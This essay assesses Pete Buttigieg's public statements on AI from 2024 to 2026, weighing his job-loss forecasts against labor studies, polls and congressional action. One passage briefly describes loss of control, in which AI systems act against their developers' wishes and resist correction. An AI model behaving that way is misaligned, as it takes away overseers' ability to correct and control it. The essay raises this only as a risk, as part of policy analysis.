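In early 2024 he took questions from students at Carnegie Mellon University, which is known for its AI research. He talked about the panel that had blown out of a Boeing jet in flight that January and how fatherhood gave him hope, then turned briefly to AI. He admitted that his ideas for it were not exciting, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Artificial Intelligence is here to stay* (2024) called them "boring" but practical. It said many other politicians were thinking along the same lines. He was discussing AI as a useful tool, whereas the following year he would predict upheaval.

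Buttigieg mentioned AI in only half a sentence of his March 2025 statement about Michigan. Explaining why politicians needed new ways to reach people, he wrote that the media would soon change even more as AI "deepens its role as editor and, newly, as creator." He also listed "the proper role of technology" among the subjects he planned to work on, along with infrastructure, climate, poverty and several others. The statement did not connect AI with jobs or suggest that he thought it more urgent than the other subjects.

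He sounded more alarmed later that spring, after Education Secretary Linda McMahon said "A1" when she meant AI. Buttigieg said that he loved A1 steak sauce, but that artificial intelligence was one of the most important things confronting humanity and the sauce was not. He added that anyone who did not understand that probably should not be leading an important federal agency. Although he was joking at a Trump appointee's expense, the remark shows that he already ranked AI among the most important issues in the world, which he had not done in March.

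In his June 2025 essay, *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, he wrote that over "the last few weeks" he had spent more time studying AI, "the people working on it, and the activity around it." This had convinced him that American society was badly underprepared, and he included his own party in the criticism. If "the last few weeks" is accurate, he probably began this study after the steak sauce remark. In that case, the study did not first persuade him that AI mattered, though it may have persuaded him that politicians were doing far too little about it.

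The essay does not name anyone he talked to or anything he read. He could have met AI company executives, safety researchers, economists or union leaders, and each group would have given him a different picture. The phrase "studying the people working on it" does not establish that he met any of them. Without names, it is hard to tell whose arguments persuaded him or whether he heard opposing ones.

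Buttigieg's stated motive was to get politicians to discuss AI quickly and in more depth, and he promised to help develop a response "while there is still time." Others soon connected the subject with his political ambitions. One reader replied to the essay by asking him to keep 2028 in mind. NPR's Steve Inskeep introduced him as "a potential presidential contender" in *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI*, an article about their July interview.

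Talking about AI helped Buttigieg politically by giving him a subject besides his record under Biden, and it suited a candidate who wanted to represent the next generation. It also mattered to voters, 37 percent of whom said in Emerson's November 2026 poll that regulating the AI industry should be a top priority for Congress. But 57 percent said the same about the cost of living, which made it a better subject for a politician looking only for votes.

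The publicity for his book *Next* lists the "big swings" it proposes, including constitutional amendments, changes to Congress and the Supreme Court, and a politics beyond the two-party system. The list doesn't include AI, which is also slight evidence against the idea that he took up AI as a campaign theme.

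## What does he say about AI, and how well does it hold up?

### AI as part of everyday life

In the June 2025 essay, Buttigieg argues that politicians treat AI as a technology issue when they should be asking how it will change people's lives. He expects changes to work, wealth, citizenship and loneliness as deep as those of the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. Some would probably arrive within three to five years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

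American voters have since come to see AI in much this way. By February 2026 they were blaming data centers for high energy bills and worrying that AI would eliminate jobs, according to Axios' *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* (2026). Buttigieg did not foresee how much data centers would matter to voters. A 2026 Fox News poll found that 70 percent of voters opposed having an AI data center in their community. The essay mentions data centers once, in a remark that AI concerns more people than investors and the owner of a cornfield where someone is building one.

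He also predicted that the coming policy battles would not be about whether to be for or against AI. That prediction has held up poorly. New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and Ocasio-Cortez is leading a House bill for a data center pause. Sanders went further and called on AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

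In the essay, Buttigieg complains that neither President Trump nor his opposition had made their AI policies clear. That was unfair to the administration, because Vice President JD Vance had set out four priorities in a Paris speech in February 2025: keeping America's lead, resisting excessive regulation, preventing ideological censorship and making sure that workers benefit (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). The White House published a fuller action plan a month after the essay. The Democrats had a record too, since President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI in 2023, when Buttigieg was in his Cabinet. But Buttigieg was asking for as much economic and political imagination as the country needed in the Great Depression, and neither party had proposed anything on that scale.

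Buttigieg mainly argues that politics will decide whether AI makes people better or worse off. No evidence from 2026 can settle this, but his view explains why he spends so little of the essay on the technology. He wants to know who will gain from AI, who will lose and who gets to decide.

### What he added on NPR

In the NPR interview a month later, Buttigieg was more specific. He told Inskeep that half of entry-level jobs "might not be there" in three or four years, which means between mid-2028 and mid-2029. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Buttigieg left out "white-collar", which makes his forecast much broader, since many entry-level jobs are in kitchens, warehouses and hospitals.

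He compared the shock from AI with the loss of Midwestern auto jobs in his childhood and said it could be ten times, "maybe 100 times", more disruptive. He did not think anyone could stop AI. He said safety regulation was important but would not address job losses, because helping people through them is a question about the economy rather than about regulating technology. He said good political choices might give people a shorter workweek and more money, while bad ones would leave a few people with even more wealth and power.

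Buttigieg acknowledged other dangers only in passing. In the essay, he writes that the physically dangerous and "potentially nefarious" effects of AI are enormous and will take great effort and wisdom to manage. On NPR, he said people already discussed "apocalyptic scenarios" a lot. He did not discuss loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes and resist correction. That is a serious gap in a warning about underreaction, because some researchers consider loss of control the gravest risk.

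### From jobs to a threat to humanity

When Buttigieg discussed AI in early 2026, he still focused mainly on work. At Dartmouth College in February, he asked how AI would affect the social contract between employers and employees, according to Dartmouth's *Pete Buttigieg Encourages Public Service* (2026). That weekend, while campaigning in New Hampshire for Representative Chris Pappas, he called for "a new social contract" in response to AI.

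In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to halt the technology and a pause on data centers. Buttigieg did not respond. Neither did about half of the others, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thinks. Still, it was odd that he didn't answer, because he had accused politicians of avoiding the subject. Limits on data center construction also mattered to many voters, with 42 percent of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day rating them as very important or as their most important issue.

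On September 13, Buttigieg said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity, and he asked for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation. Five days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Within a day, at least 22 elected politicians had replied with calls for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026).

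On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He also argued that China would overtake the United States if the government began regulating AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Buttigieg said he was "shocked" to hear Johnson warn against moving too quickly when AI was moving quickly. In the clip, which the journalist Aaron Rupar posted online, Buttigieg called it deeply dangerous for Congress to "sit on its hands" (Rupar, 2026).

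His September position is compatible with what he said on NPR, where he called safety regulation important, but the emphasis is very different. In 2025 he mentioned catastrophic risk mainly to turn attention to jobs. By September 2026 he was asking for some of the strictest regulation that any American industry faces, the kind that requires a company to get government approval before it can run a reactor or put a new model of airliner into service.

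### Ten to 100 times the auto industry

Buttigieg's comparison with the auto industry starts from the wrong date. Some Midwestern towns lost plants in the 1990s, but the number of U.S. jobs making motor vehicles and parts rose from about 1.05 million in 1990 to 1.31 million in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It then fell to about 660,000 by 2009. The 2008 recession caused many of those losses, along with the trade and automation that Buttigieg blames.

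The years from 2000 to 2009 are therefore the most favorable to his comparison. The industry lost about 650,000 jobs in nine years, or 72,000 a year. Buttigieg said AI would be worse because it would spread more widely and move faster, so jobs lost per year is a reasonable measure of what he meant. The table applies multiples of that rate to the four years he gave and compares the losses with the total of roughly 160 million American payroll jobs.

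| Size of the shock | Jobs lost per year | Jobs lost in four years | Share of all payroll jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto industry, 2000–2009 rate | 72,000 | 290,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 720,000 | 2.9 million | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 7.2 million | 29 million | 18% |

The United States lost about 8.7 million jobs in roughly two years during and after the 2008 recession, or more than 4 million a year. The low end of his range, ten times the auto losses, would be much milder than that. The high end, a hundred times the auto losses, would be far worse and last twice as long, and if few of the people who lost jobs found new work, unemployment would reach the top of Amodei's range. A government could handle the low end with its existing programs but would need something new for the high end.

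Buttigieg later gave a much lower minimum. In an undated interview, apparently from the 2026 midterm campaign, he said that AI would cause at least as much job disruption as the industrial Midwest saw when he was growing up, and potentially much more (Harvard Political Review's *The New American Era*). That is easier to defend than the figure he gave NPR. But a forecast that ranges from the same number of job losses as in the auto industry to 100 times as many is almost impossible to prove wrong, and losing 72,000 jobs a year would barely show in national statistics, however badly it hurt particular towns.

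### Entry-level jobs so far

It is too early to say whether half of entry-level jobs will disappear by mid-2029, but there is some evidence that young workers are already losing out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Since late 2022, employment in this group had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed workers.

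If that gap kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 30 percent by mid-2029, and only in the most exposed occupations. Buttigieg's forecast covers all entry-level work, so it will come true only if the losses speed up and spread to less exposed occupations. They might, because AI models can do far more of an office worker's job now than they could when the Stanford researchers collected their data.

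Other economists have found less effect on jobs. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the American mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but this finding gives little support to its chief executive's warning.

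Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known argument for a slow effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. His figures came from studies of models that are now several generations old, so they understate what AI can do. It is harder to dismiss his broader point that a company has to spend time and money reorganizing its work before a capable model replaces anyone.

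Buttigieg's forecast therefore depends on how fast employers change as well as on how fast AI improves. The labor studies do not rule it out, but so far they show a slower and narrower decline than the one he described. He said only that it "might" happen, and a politician can prepare for a possible shock without showing that it is the most likely outcome, but he would need better evidence to present the loss of half of entry-level jobs as a planning assumption.

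### Can anyone slow it down?

Buttigieg told NPR that it was "just not realistic" to think anyone could stop AI, because China and many others were developing it too. Nobody has stopped it since, but in 2026 some of the people building AI began to act as if they could at least slow it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that summer that the company had temporarily paused some training. In September Amodei called for a slowdown across the leading companies, and Trump rejected calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

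Buttigieg's remark on NPR addressed stopping AI but not slowing it. This weakens his argument, because he says politics will decide how AI turns out, yet he treats its speed as something politics has to accept. Trump's refusal was a political choice too. Speed also matters a great deal to job displacement, since workers and schools can adjust much more easily to a change over 20 years than to the same change over four.

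His best reason for thinking otherwise is that if American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones could catch up, and the jobs might disappear anyway. Johnson uses competition with China as a reason not to regulate, whereas Buttigieg concludes that the government should prepare for the consequences. The regulation he asked for in September would probably slow AI somewhat, whether or not he intends that, because companies would have to wait for approval.

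### Is Washington still underreacting?

This charge was largely fair when Buttigieg made it in 2025. Inskeep pointed out that since 2022 lawmakers had been calling AI the most important issue of their lifetimes but had done little about it. Congress had also come close to imposing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

Politicians now talk about AI constantly, but federal law has hardly changed. In mid-September 2026, Congress was still far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Two weeks later, Johnson joined Trump and several technology executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll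 Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

The bills have become more ambitious. By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, but states have done more. On September 9, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety bills.

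These are mostly safety measures. Buttigieg complained in 2025 that politicians had no answer to job displacement, and he still has a good case. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI, which would help the government count displaced workers but would not support them. Much of the practical work has come from outside Washington. In June 2026 a new bipartisan nonprofit set out to help people who lose their jobs to AI, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). Gina Raimondo, who served with Buttigieg in Biden's Cabinet as commerce secretary, said in November that she had "almost no confidence" the federal government would deal with the problem (The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026)).

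### What would he do about it?

An obvious objection is that Buttigieg describes the problem at length but offers little to solve it. One reader of his June 2025 essay asked him which danger was most imminent and what citizens could do about it. In the essay, he had promised to have "much more to say" in the months ahead.

His fullest answer on jobs is in the Harvard Political Review interview. He argues that nobody knows how much disruption is coming, so the best policies are ones that grow with it and use some of the wealth AI creates to cushion the people it hurts. Unemployment insurance already works a little like this, because benefits can last longer in states where unemployment is high. A program like this would cost little if the skeptical economists are right and expand quickly if Buttigieg is. Congress also wouldn't have to settle on a forecast before acting.

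So far he has described a principle rather than a program. He did not name a tax, a benefit or a sum, or say how the government would tell a job lost to AI from one lost for any other reason. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, is more systematic, sorting the possible responses into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Buttigieg's cushion would be a buffer, and the regulation he wants might act as a brake.

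Some of his possible rivals for 2028 have committed to more than he has, though they have not solved the problem either. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supports a data center pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. In September he proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes, with criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Buttigieg asked for something similar a few days later. Khanna's call for "real protections against mass displacement" is about as vague as Buttigieg's social contract.

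Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, who has had to make decisions about AI in office, signed tax breaks for data centers in 2019, proposed suspending them in February 2026 and had revoked them by August. Ocasio-Cortez has the clearest position on data center construction, but her chief of staff would not comment on Sanders's proposal to halt the technology itself. None of the possible candidates Axios asked endorsed that proposal, so Buttigieg's belief that AI will go on developing does little to set him apart from them.
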